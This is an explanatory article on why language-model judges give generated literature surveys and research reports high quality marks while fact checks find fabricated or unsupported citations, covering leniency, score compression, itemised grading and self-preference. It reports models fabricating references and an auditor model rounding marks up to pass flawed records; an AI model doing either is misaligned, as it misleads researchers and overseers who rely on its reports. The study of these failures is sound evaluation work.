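# Why language models rate generated scientific text highly when fact checks do not

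## What a quality grade measures and what a fact check measures

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes text in reply to a request. Such programs now produce literature surveys, research reports and whole scientific papers, and they also grade these texts. An evaluator gives the model a text, a list of criteria and a scale, and the model returns a mark, often with a few sentences of reasons. A language model in this role is a *judge*, and its mark is a *judge score*. In a fact check, a person or program compares each reference and statement in the text with something outside it, such as a bibliographic database, the cited paper or the records of an experiment. This is an *external check*, and the person or program that does it is the *checker*.

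Quality grades and fact checks often disagree. A text can get close to full marks for quality even when some of the papers it cites don't exist. Such references have also reached the published literature. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. It also cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing help from a language model.

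### How language models became graders

Model grading came into wide use in 2023, beginning with chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They wanted to know which chatbot people preferred, but asking people was slow and expensive, so they tried using GPT-4 instead. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. The study therefore tested how well GPT-4 matched human preference. Zheng and colleagues noted as a limitation that their score combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number.

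Systems that write literature surveys followed within a year. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built one, *AutoSurvey*, that takes about three minutes and $1.20 per survey. They used language models to grade the surveys, arguing that human review is costly and does not scale. To test the models as judges, they compared the models' rankings of 20 generated surveys with experts' rankings. The best agreement, from several models combined, was a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

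Models were next used to grade whole papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented a system that does machine-learning research and has a model review the manuscripts it writes. Its developers had tested the reviewer on 500 submissions to the 2022 ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the system, describes automatic evaluation at scale as a central challenge of such work. The reviewer in that account follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, another large conference. Compared with real accept and reject decisions on papers from 2025, its verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66%. Human reviewers in a NeurIPS experiment had also reached 66%.

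Language models now judge research reports too. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) adopted GPT-5 as its judge of investment reports after comparing three models with eight domain experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), language models also wrote the reports. A GPT-5.5 judge matched an individual expert's choice between two of them 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other.

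These results are respectable, but they all measure agreement with human opinion about which text is better or which paper deserves acceptance. A judge could pass all of these tests without looking up any references. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) similarly argues that most of the evidence for judges in the wider literature concerns quality or preference on short outputs. It calls an integrity audit "different in kind" because the judge must read a long report, inspect many files and decide whether they support specific statements.

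### Self-assessment, related judges and unrelated judges

In the strict sense, *self-assessment* means that the model that wrote a text also grades it. People also apply the term to whole systems. Yamada and colleagues write that The AI Scientist "performs its own peer review", but its reviewer is a separate component that produces five reviews and a final decision, and they used it to grade papers from a wide range of underlying models. A paper from that system is self-assessed in the strict sense only when the same model writes and reviews it.

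A judge can be related to the writer without being the same model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish two such relationships. In inheritance, one model was made by further training the other or learned from its output. Models can also belong to the same family, such as two versions or sizes of GPT, and these typically share a design and much of their training text. Li and colleagues used these distinctions to study whether a judge favours a smaller model that learned from the output of a model related to the judge, but they apply equally well to writers and judges. A judge with neither tie to the writer is unrelated, though this is hard to establish because most developers do not disclose their training data.

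Many studies mix these arrangements. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, Claude-3-Haiku wrote the surveys and judged them alongside GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5-Pro, so the scores combine self-assessment with grading by unrelated models. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote clinical text about rare nerve and muscle diseases. The judges were one related model, GPT-4o-mini, and two unrelated models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

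Most published evidence on scientific text comes from judges other than the model that wrote it, some related to that model and some not, which limits what one can conclude about self-assessment. *Leniency* is a judge's tendency to score all texts higher than human experts do. *Self-preference* is its tendency to score its own text above equally good text by others. When an unrelated judge is generous, the cause is leniency, because the judge is not scoring its own text. A model that grades its own paper may show both tendencies, and one cannot tell from a single score how much each contributed.

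### Four separate measurements

*Content quality* is how well a text works as a piece of writing. Wang and colleagues divide it into coverage, structure and relevance, each scored from 1 to 5. Full marks for structure, for example, require tight organisation and smooth transitions. No score on any of the three scales depends on whether the statements are correct. Even a criterion called veracity may not test correctness. In *SurveyEval* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), veracity concerns whether the text separates facts from opinions, uses measured language and backs its assertions with evidence. The judge receives a human-written survey on the same topic for comparison, but not the cited works.

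*Reference existence* is whether a cited work is real and its bibliographic details are right. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) classifies references as exact, minor error (a real paper with, say, the wrong year or author) or major error (no matching paper). These classes do not cover whether the paper supports the claim. The bibliographic details need checking even when a link works, because some suspected fabrications in published biomedical papers attached invented titles and authors to identifiers that resolve to real, unrelated papers.

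A check of *citation support* tests whether the cited work contains what the text attributes to it. *FindLink* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, warns its judge that "a valid identifier alone does not prove support." When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite an entry in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for every clinical claim, it produced 577 distinct identifiers. About 94% of them existed, but only 15% led to a paper in the right clinical field, and even a paper in the right field may not support the sentence that cites it.

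How strictly one defines support also changes the result. Ahmed and colleagues built a system of their own that cites from a verified collection, and had GPT-4.1 compare 200 of its claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. The abstracts contradicted 1% of the claims and directly implied 53%. The rest were on topic but went beyond what the abstract stated. One can therefore report 99% or 53% from the same audit. (GPT-4.1 was a checker here, since it compared the text with outside evidence. The same model can be a judge in one study and a checker in another.)

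The term "citation recall" adds to the confusion because papers use it for different measures. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of claims that the cited papers support. For Zhao and colleagues, it is the share of a human-written survey's references that also appear in the generated survey, which is calculated without reading the papers.

*Factual truth* is whether a claim is correct, regardless of what the text cites for it. Checking it requires an authoritative source outside the text. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about perovskite solar cells, used numerical answers computed in advance from measurement records, but few scientific texts come with such answers.

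### An invented example

This example and its references are invented. A model writes a paragraph about lithium-ion batteries that makes five *claims*, or statements that can be checked separately.

| Claim | What the paragraph cites | Reference exists | Reference supports claim | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Charging in freezing cold can deposit metallic lithium inside a cell | A real paper with this finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
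| B. Cells lose capacity faster in hot storage | A real paper with this finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C. Storing a cell fully charged slows its ageing | A real paper about charging speed, with nothing on storage | Yes | No | No |
| D. Many electric-car batteries contain cobalt | A paper that does not exist | No | No | Yes |
| E. Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991 | Nothing | – | – | Yes |
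| **Result** | | **3 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **4 of 5** |

The paragraph is fluent and on topic, with a source after nearly every sentence. A judge given only the text rates it 4.6 out of 5.

The grade of 4.6 is a position on a scale of quality, so it doesn't mean that 92% of the text is right. The other three results are counts. Existence is counted over the four references, truth over the five claims, and support over pairs of a claim and its reference. For support, the evaluator has to choose how to treat the non-existent paper and the uncited claim. Counting the non-existent paper as a failure gives 2 of 4, and counting the uncited claim as unsupported too gives 2 of 5. Leaving both out gives 2 of 3.

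Small changes to the paragraph show why one result can't be calculated from another. If the writer replaces the fake reference for D with a real paper that supports it, existence rises to 4 of 4 and support to 3 of 4, but truth stays at 4 of 5 and the paragraph reads the same. If the writer instead corrects claim C and keeps its irrelevant reference, truth rises to 5 of 5 and support doesn't change. If the writer deletes every reference, truth is still 4 of 5, but existence and support can no longer be measured.

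A paper that does not exist cannot support a claim, so the number of supported citations can never exceed the number of real references. With three real references, for example, anywhere from zero to three citations could be supported. A supported claim can still be false, because the cited paper may itself be wrong. The three checks average 68%, but that figure does not measure any property of the paragraph, and it would hide the false claim about storage from a reader who owns a battery.

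Published figures can closely resemble the invented ones. The longest surveys from Wang and colleagues' system averaged 4.62 out of 5 for content quality, and by their automatic measure, the cited papers failed to support about 18% of the claims. Human-written surveys scored 4.88, with about 14% of claims unsupported, so part of the system's 18% may come from the measure or from habits that human authors share.

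### Bias, blindness or a different measurement

A paragraph with a false claim and a fake reference gets 4.6 because the grade is biased, because the judge misses the errors, or because the grade measures something other than factual accuracy.

A biased judge gives too high a mark even when it sees the error. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports a clear case, in which a model audited research records containing planted flaws. For one kind of flaw, the auditor flagged the problem as critical in 22 of 23 cases but did not lower the mark for it as far as the scoring rules required. In 17 of 23 records, it also rounded its overall mark up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output, would be another form of bias. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of it in GPT-4 and Claude-v1 but not in GPT-3.5, and judged their data too limited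 to settle the question.

A judge is blind to an error when it has nothing to compare the text with. The GPT-4.1 text in Ahmed and colleagues' study contained only two distinct PubMed identifiers across 36 clinical cases, and both led to papers in unrelated fields. The three judges still gave it 4.34 out of 5 for verifiability. When Ahmed and colleagues added a report on which identifiers were real and relevant, the same judges gave it 1.38. Three neurologists, who worked without that report, gave average marks between 2.35 and 3.03. The judges' drop from 4.34 to 1.38 is strong evidence that their first mark was high because they lacked information, not because they favoured the text. It is weaker evidence that judges can check references, since the report had already done the checking. In the perovskite study, similarly, the answer key made judges trustworthy, and passages retrieved from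 the literature were no substitute for it.

A judge without evidence can also be too harsh. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether citations in human-written papers were correct. Given abstracts to work from, it accepted only 16 to 17% of the correct ones.

The remaining possibility is that the grade is accurate and people misread it. A scale for coverage, structure and relevance doesn't measure whether references are real, so a well-organised survey can earn a high grade even with a fake reference. *ResearchQA* (2026) takes roughly this view of current practice. It says evaluator scores reward "plausible prose" and calls for a separate measure on which a fabricated citation fails however good the answer is.

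Each cause has a different remedy. If the judge is biased, the evaluator can use another judge or correct the marks. If the judge is blind to errors, it needs evidence. If the grade measures something other than what the fact check measures, improving the judge won't help, and the evaluator needs a second measurement. All three causes can affect the same mark, so to separate them an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time: who wrote the text (with quality held equal), what evidence the judge receives, or which criteria it applies.

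## How a model grades a scientific text and why the marks run high

The evaluator writes a prompt, the input to the judge, that contains the text, the criteria and the scale. The prompt usually also specifies the format of the answer so that a program can extract the mark. The evaluator's choices in this setup can raise or lower the mark even if the text stays the same.

### Choosing the criteria

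*LiveResearchBench* (2025) tests systems that search the web and write long reports, on tasks that include literature reviews. To check whether a report gives sources for its factual claims, the evaluators tell the judge to read sentence by sentence, quote and count every problem, and then give a score with a short explanation. They also tell it not to inflate the score and to ignore factual accuracy, which they treat as a separate criterion. Their prompt for depth of analysis excludes factual correctness, traceable citations, style and length.

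Other evaluators include accuracy in a general mark. *SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade each section of a computer-science survey independently, from 0 to 5. The absence of errors was one of five criteria, alongside fluency, logical clarity, redundancy and clarity of description. Grading sections independently makes contradictions between them hard to catch. The final mark was the average over all sections, so one bad section among many good ones could have little effect on it.

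### Single scores, comparisons and reference texts

A judge can score one text at a time or choose the better of two. Choosing between two avoids having to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, and if the judge overrates both texts equally, the errors cancel out. But a text can win even when both are poor.

Judges may also favour a text because of its place in the prompt. *LiveResearchBench* therefore presents each pair of reports in both orders when comparing their depth, and averages the results. Each report gets up to 25 points, and a difference of one point or less counts as a tie. Length can sway a judge too, so the prompt includes a warning that a longer report is not necessarily a deeper one.

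Some evaluators also give the judge a human-written text on the same topic. For a second score in *SurGE*, the judge received the headings of a generated survey and a published one, and rated how closely they matched. Evaluators still use reference texts with recent models. In *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 grades reports on one benchmark with the help of reference reports that the writing system never sees. A reference gives the judge a fixed point of comparison, but it also makes the mark depend on similarity to the reference, so a sound survey with an unusual structure would lose marks.

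Using several judges can reduce the influence of any one model's habits, including self-preference. *LiveResearchBench* averages the marks of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Claude 4 Sonnet was also tried but dropped because its agreement with human experts was low and inconsistent. Averaging helps when judges make different mistakes, but if they are all too generous, the average will be too.

### Why marks bunch near the top

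*Score compression* occurs when a judge uses only a small part of the scale, usually the top. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) encountered it in *SciSage* while testing a system that writes literature surveys. They first graded the surveys' language with a 100-point prompt from earlier work, and most texts received similarly high marks. When they switched to a 10-point rubric and multiplied the results by ten, the marks spread out, and the average language marks of the four systems tested ranged from 68 to 86.

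A 100-step scale allows a judge to make fine distinctions but doesn't ensure that it will. Shi and colleagues changed both the wording of the prompt and the number of steps, so their comparison can't show which change widened the spread. A wider spread also doesn't prove that the better surveys received higher marks. Qwen3-32B both wrote and graded the surveys, so self-preference may have contributed to the high marks.

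Some criteria are easy to meet. Shi and colleagues used a scale with five described levels for relevance to the topic, and all four systems scored 99 or 100 after conversion to a 100-point scale. These marks may well be right, since language models rarely wander off topic. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the marks no longer help to tell systems apart.

Surveys can also get near-perfect marks even when their sources differ greatly. One of the four systems scored 100 for relevance and had the highest language mark, 86, but its surveys contained only 130 of the 3,844 references that human authors had cited on the same topics. SciSage's surveys contained 1,510. A reference missing from the human-written survey may still be real and suitable, so these counts don't measure whether references exist, but they do show how little the two quality marks depended on which papers a survey cited.

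The content marks in *SurGE* also fell in a narrow range, with six systems averaging between 4.56 and 4.93 out of 5. Su and colleagues also used a small language model to compare each citing sentence with the title and abstract of the cited paper. A citation earned 1 point if the abstract supported the sentence, 0.5 if it neither supported nor contradicted the sentence, and 0 if the abstract contradicted the sentence or the paper was missing from their collection. The six systems' average citation scores were between 0.25 and 0.49. The system with the highest content mark had the second-lowest citation score, 0.32.

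The structure score, for which the judge had human-written headings for comparison, varied much more. The best system's average was about twice the worst system's. This may be partly because matching a particular outline is harder than writing fluently.

### Replacing one grade with many small questions

Besides compressing the scale, a judge may examine the text only superficially. The *LiveResearchBench* evaluators first tried the simplest method, asking a judge for one mark on a scale with described levels. In a conference presentation of the benchmark, Wang, Ming and colleagues reported that marks from 1 to 5 agreed with human judgement less than 50% of the time. The paper reports less than 60% agreement for a fixed range such as 0 to 10, even with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Both figures come from preliminary tests with no stated sample size, so they are best read as a warning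 about the method.

The evaluators then read the judges' explanations and found many of them shallow, such as "the report is overall well written". Once a judge had rated a report favourably at first, it rarely examined the details, so it missed errors and gave too high a mark. This account is based on reading the replies, and no experiment tested it directly. It would explain why a single overall score is especially prone to leniency, because the judge can produce a plausible number without finding errors or looking closely.

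Three methods replaced the single mark. For presentation and coverage, the judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether every entry in the reference list appears in the text. For consistency and missing citations, it lists individual problems, and the number of problems determines the score. A report with no uncited claims gets 100, one with nine or ten gets 50, and one with 18 or more gets 10. For depth, the judge compares two reports. A vague good impression has less influence on the first two methods because the judge has to make a specific decision about each item.

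The reported agreement with people was much higher than before, but the figures measure different things.

| Criterion | Method | Reported agreement | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Checklist | 98.3% of 300 questions | A person preferred the answer of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or both |
| Coverage | Checklist | 100% of 72 questions | The same |
| Depth | Comparison of two reports | 92.5% of 40 pairs on which the candidate judges had disagreed | The same |
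| Consistency | Count of problems | 82% of 128 problems | A person agreed that the problem was real |
| Missing citations | Count of problems | 85.9% of 128 problems | The same |

The first three figures overstate the judges' agreement with the person. If two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the person's answer, and *LiveResearchBench* counts that as agreement. On presentation, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone reached 95% agreement and GPT-5 alone reached 85%. The person first answered the question independently, but then saw the judges' reasons before stating a preference.

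The last two figures measure how often the judges raised false alarms. They don't count the problems the judges missed, which matter more to someone worried about high marks. A judge that found one real inconsistency and overlooked twenty would score 100%.

*DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks in companies, provides cleaner evidence for using narrow questions. Four people and a model judge each decided whether individual findings from generated reports appeared in a list of correct findings. They agreed on just over 91% of 264 decisions. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge was given the correct findings, so this result supports asking narrow questions with an answer key, which is an easier task than finding errors without one.

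Itemised grading has become common, and it can take a lot of work. One benchmark in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* has 9,430 criteria drawn from expert-written articles, and preparing it included more than 400 hours of expert review.

Counting problems again makes the score depend on the text's length, though in a different way. Under the scale for missing citations, a long report with 18 uncited claims out of 300 gets 10 points, while a short one with nine uncited claims out of ten gets 50. Evaluators comparing texts of different lengths should therefore divide the number of problems by the number of claims.

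### How much higher judges score than experts

Measuring a judge's leniency requires marks from both people and the judge for the same texts on the same scale. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares such marks for 30 research reports on many topics, not only scientific ones. Eleven doctoral students in computer science rated the reports from 1 to 5. Their marks averaged 4.04, and the judge's averaged 4.48.

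The judge gave higher marks than the students on all five criteria. The gap was smallest for coherence (0.25) and largest for depth (0.56) and breadth (0.55). For credibility, which included the quality of citations, the judge gave 3.73 and the students 3.33. Both gave their lowest marks on this criterion, so the judge did mark down weak sourcing.

Huang and colleagues call the judge "slightly more positive" than the students. The overall gap of 0.43 (calculated before rounding) is only about a tenth of the distance from 1 to 5, but it is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the students' marks, 0.45, and so about the size of a typical difference between reports. A judge score of 4.4 could therefore make a report look well above average when students would have given it an average mark.

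The judge rated even more generously when it scored 30 of the sources that the systems had found, giving them an average of 4.02 against the students' 3.38. The largest gap, 0.75, was for how up to date the sources were. Some pages had no clear publication date, which left the students unsure, while the judge could guess from its training and from clues in the text. Huang and colleagues treat this as an advantage for the judge, and it may be, but a confident guess can also be wrong, and comparing the averages doesn't show how often the judge's guesses were.

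Subtracting 0.43 from every judge score would be a suitable correction only for similar reports, criteria and judges, and even here the gap varied with the criterion. The two averages also can't show whether the judge and the students ranked the reports in the same order, since a judge whose scores are too high can still rank texts well.

### Whether judges and experts prefer the same texts

Su and colleagues compared the judge's content marks with rankings by doctoral researchers who had experience of peer review. The researchers ranked four anonymous surveys on each topic, three written by language models and one by human authors. The rank correlation was 0.88, but it fell to 0.70 when the human-written surveys were excluded. Those surveys were clearly better than the others, so including them made the judge's task easier. The lower figure is more relevant to someone choosing between generated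 texts.

Kendall's tau, a second measure from the same test, is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs that the judge and the researchers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.59 for the three generated surveys, which means that the judge and the researchers agreed on about 80% of pairs if there were no ties. The three systems' content marks averaged 4.67, 4.74 and 4.85 across the whole benchmark, so even marks this close together can contain useful information about order.

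*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found a much sharper disagreement when it examined the novelty of research questions. The study used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions pursued in 746 computer-science papers. Six models then read the earlier papers behind each question and proposed five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in existing research.

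When the judges scored each question separately, the best of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 2.08 for non-obviousness, compared with 1.55 for the authors' question. Both judges scored GPT-5.5's best question higher in 27% of cases, and 59% counted as ties. When the judges saw the questions side by side, GPT-5.5's share of wins rose to 49% and ties fell to 37%.

Two experts then compared 50 pairs of questions for non-obviousness without knowing where the questions came from. They preferred the opposite side.

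| Who compared the questions | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of pairs, while a judge and an expert agreed on between 22% and 40%. Self-preference in the strict sense can't explain the result, because neither judge had written GPT-5.5's questions. The judges seem to have rewarded questions that had the form of a research gap. According to the experts, many of GPT-5.5's questions copied that form but were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers.

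Gemini 3.1 Pro could detect the weakness when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about it specifically. They had it rate how closely a question depended on a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3. It gave the authors' questions 0.47 and the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions 1.35. This supports itemised grading, but somebody first has to know which weakness to ask about.

The design may inflate the judges' scores. The highest of five imperfect scores is likely to be too high, and the authors had only one question in each contest. The human comparison involved only two experts and one criterion. Even so, an evaluator who relied on either judge would have been wrong about what these experts valued.

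*The Alien Space of Science* provides evidence on the other side. Fifty participants with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or artificial intelligence each compared one of ten pairs of research reports, with five participants per pair. The GPT-5.5 judge, applying the same criteria, agreed with individual participants' choices 68% of the time, while two participants who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The judge also matched the majority choice on eight of the ten pairs.

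A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another without having better judgement than they do. Suppose that each expert independently picks the generally preferred report 70% of the time. Two experts will then make the same choice in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while a judge that always picks the generally preferred report will match an individual expert in 70% of cases. The 68% result is therefore what one would expect from a judge that closely follows the common opinion.

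The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement is wide, running from 54% to 80%, and it includes the experts' 58%. The study gives good reason to think that the judge was comparable to an individual expert, but it can't establish that the judge was better. Low agreement among people is common in this kind of work. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), where more than 70 annotators with master's degrees evaluated research reports, agreement between them was 68%.

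Two differences between the 2026 studies may explain their opposite results. In *The Alien Space of Science*, one automated system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had produced all the reports, so any general preference for that kind of writing would have helped both reports in a pair equally. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared a model's ideas with those of human researchers, so a preference for the model's kind of question could decide the result. They also asked only about non-obviousness, which may be harder for a judge to recognise than overall quality. On this evidence, judges are more reliable at choosing between similar generated reports than at deciding whether a model's ideas are more novel than a researcher's.

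### What agreement with experts implies about accuracy

Agreement with experts shows that a judge has some ability to identify accurate texts if the experts looked up the references and checked the claims. If they only read the reports and gave an overall opinion, they could have missed the same fabricated reference as the judge. Both would then prefer the same faulty report, and this would count as agreement in the study.

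The experts' marks are therefore a suitable standard for judging a model's leniency, but they don't fully measure accuracy. A report that the students in Huang and colleagues' study gave a 4 may still have been inaccurate.

*LiveResearchBench* shows that a system can score well for quality even when its reports contain many citation errors. Its evaluators gave another judge web access and had it check the cited links in reports from three of the strongest systems. One of them, Open Deep Research, had scored 81 out of 100 for presentation and had the highest average over the four main quality criteria. Its market-analysis reports averaged 92 citation errors each. In about 12 cases the link didn't work, in another 12 it led to an irrelevant page, and in 68 the cited page didn't support the claim.

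The checker can make mistakes too. Wang, Ming and colleagues report 87% agreement between the checker and people, so the count of 92 is approximate. But that is too many errors to blame on the checker alone, and they occurred in reports whose presentation was marked by judges with a reported 98% agreement with people.

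## Testing whether a judge favours its own writing

A judge that gives its own report 4.6 out of 5 may be favouring that report, or it may give every report a high mark. To tell which, an evaluator needs the judge's verdicts on other models' texts and an independent opinion of which texts are better. Most researchers ask the judge to choose between two texts, so that general leniency cancels out.

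### A formula for self-preference

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapted a measure from research on fairness in automated decisions. It uses pairs in which the judge wrote one of the two texts and people have said which they prefer. The evaluator separates the pairs in which people preferred the judge's text from those in which they preferred the other text, and calculates how often the judge agrees with people in each group:

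self-preference = P(judge picks its own text | people preferred the judge's text) − P(judge picks the other text | people preferred the other text)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". A result of 0 means the judge agrees with people equally often whoever wrote the text they preferred. A judge that always picks its own text scores 1. A negative result means the judge undervalues its own text.

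In this invented example, a judge compares 200 pairs of literature surveys.

| | Judge picks its own survey | Judge picks the other survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred the judge's survey | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People preferred the other survey | 32 | 48 | 80 |

The judge agrees with people in 108 of the 120 pairs where they preferred its own survey (top row, 0.90) and in 48 of the 80 pairs where they preferred the other survey (bottom row, 0.60). Its self-preference is therefore 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The judge picked its own survey in 140 of the 200 pairs (70%), but that figure alone would be misleading because people also preferred its surveys in 60% of pairs.

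Wataoka and colleagues applied the formula to eight models, using chatbot conversations with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred another model's. Its self-preference score of 0.52 was the highest of the eight, and three models had negative scores. When one user asked for a list of blue items, people preferred a plain list from GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects. Such disagreements are about style in short answers and may not carry over to a literature survey.

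### Recognition and familiarity

The judge's prompt doesn't say who wrote each text, so something in the text itself must produce the preference. The judge may recognise its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles, then compare their summaries with those of the other models and of human writers. In separate prompts, the models chose the better summary and the one they had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy.

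In the main experiment, Panickssery and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, to teach GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. They used 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. The better a trained version recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of two summaries or counting their vowels, fell on the same line. Fine-tuning had not improved the models' writing, since judges slightly preferred the summaries written before it.

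Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its author, sometimes swapping the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary wrongly labelled as their own, but on the other, the labels made no clear difference. The researchers note that the correlation between recognition and preference doesn't by itself prove that one causes the other.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, provide more direct evidence that identifying text as its own causes a model to favour it. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify answers by another model, Qwen 3.0 30B, as its own. When GPT-OSS then ranked many models' answers to everyday instructions, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 positions higher than before the training. They also trained three models to recognise their own answers. Two then ranked those answers higher,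 by up to 0.76 positions, while the third mostly ranked its own lower.

After special training, recognising its own writing can therefore cause a judge to prefer it, but it is less clear that ordinary judges recognise their own writing well. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models performed close to chance when they had to name which of the ten had written a text. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to identify the text they consider better as their own. Such a judge would show a correlation between recognition and preference even if it couldn't recognise its own style.

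The other main explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Perplexity* combines these probabilities over a whole text. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigned every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, the same as if it chose among four equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means the text is close to what the model would have written. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it consists largely of tokens that the model assigned high probabilities.

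Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Most of the six models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, most of these models chose an answer about equally often whether they or another model had written it. On this account, a judge favours its own text because that text is usually the most familiar to it.

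*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) supports the premise, finding that each of five models was less uncertain about the next token in its own text than in any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and largest in those with about 70 billion. However, these results measure predictions, not grades. Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and text length than to perplexity.

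It is still unclear whether a judge favours its own writing because it recognises the text as its own or because the text is familiar. The cause matters when choosing a judge. An unrelated judge should solve the problem if the cause is recognition, but it may still favour text by other models if the cause is familiarity, because many models have learned from similar data and write alike.

### When the judge's own text is better

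A strong model may prefer its own text because that text is better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Comparing the model's choices with people's doesn't fully solve this problem, because people make mistakes too.

A judge can have a high self-preference score without being biased. Suppose that a strong model writes the better text in 180 of 200 pairs, and that people identify the better text 90% of the time. (Two such people would agree with each other 82% of the time, close to the 81% that Zheng and colleagues measured.) People will prefer the strong model's text in 164 pairs, 162 times correctly and twice by mistake. They will prefer the other text in 36 pairs, 18 times correctly and 18 times by mistake. If the strong model judged these pairs and always picked the better text, it would agree with people in 162 of the 164 pairs and in 18 of the 36. Its self-preference would be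 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, close to GPT-4's 0.52. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs used to calculate its score, so at least part of that score could have arisen in this way.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the problem by using tasks with known answers: maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly, Chen and colleagues calculated two figures:

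- The *legitimate self-preference ratio* is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its answer was right.
- The *harmful self-preference propensity* is the share of cases with a wrong answer from the judge and a right one from the other model in which the judge still preferred its own.

For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the legitimate ratio on maths was about 97%, while the harmful propensity was 86%. Both can be high because the ratio is a share of the judge's votes for itself, while the propensity is a share of the cases where its own answer is wrong. If a judge is right in 180 cases and wrong in 20, and votes for itself in 178 of the cases it got right and 17 of those it got wrong, then 91% of its votes for itself are justified (178 of 195). But it has also preferred 85% of its own wrong answers (17 of 20).

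Chen and colleagues found that models with better answers were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. Most of the self-preference in strong models was therefore justified. But stronger models were more likely to favour their own answers in the few cases where those answers were wrong, especially on maths and factual questions. This may make self-assessment less reliable, because it requires a model to find errors it has just made.

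### Separating self-preference from difficulty

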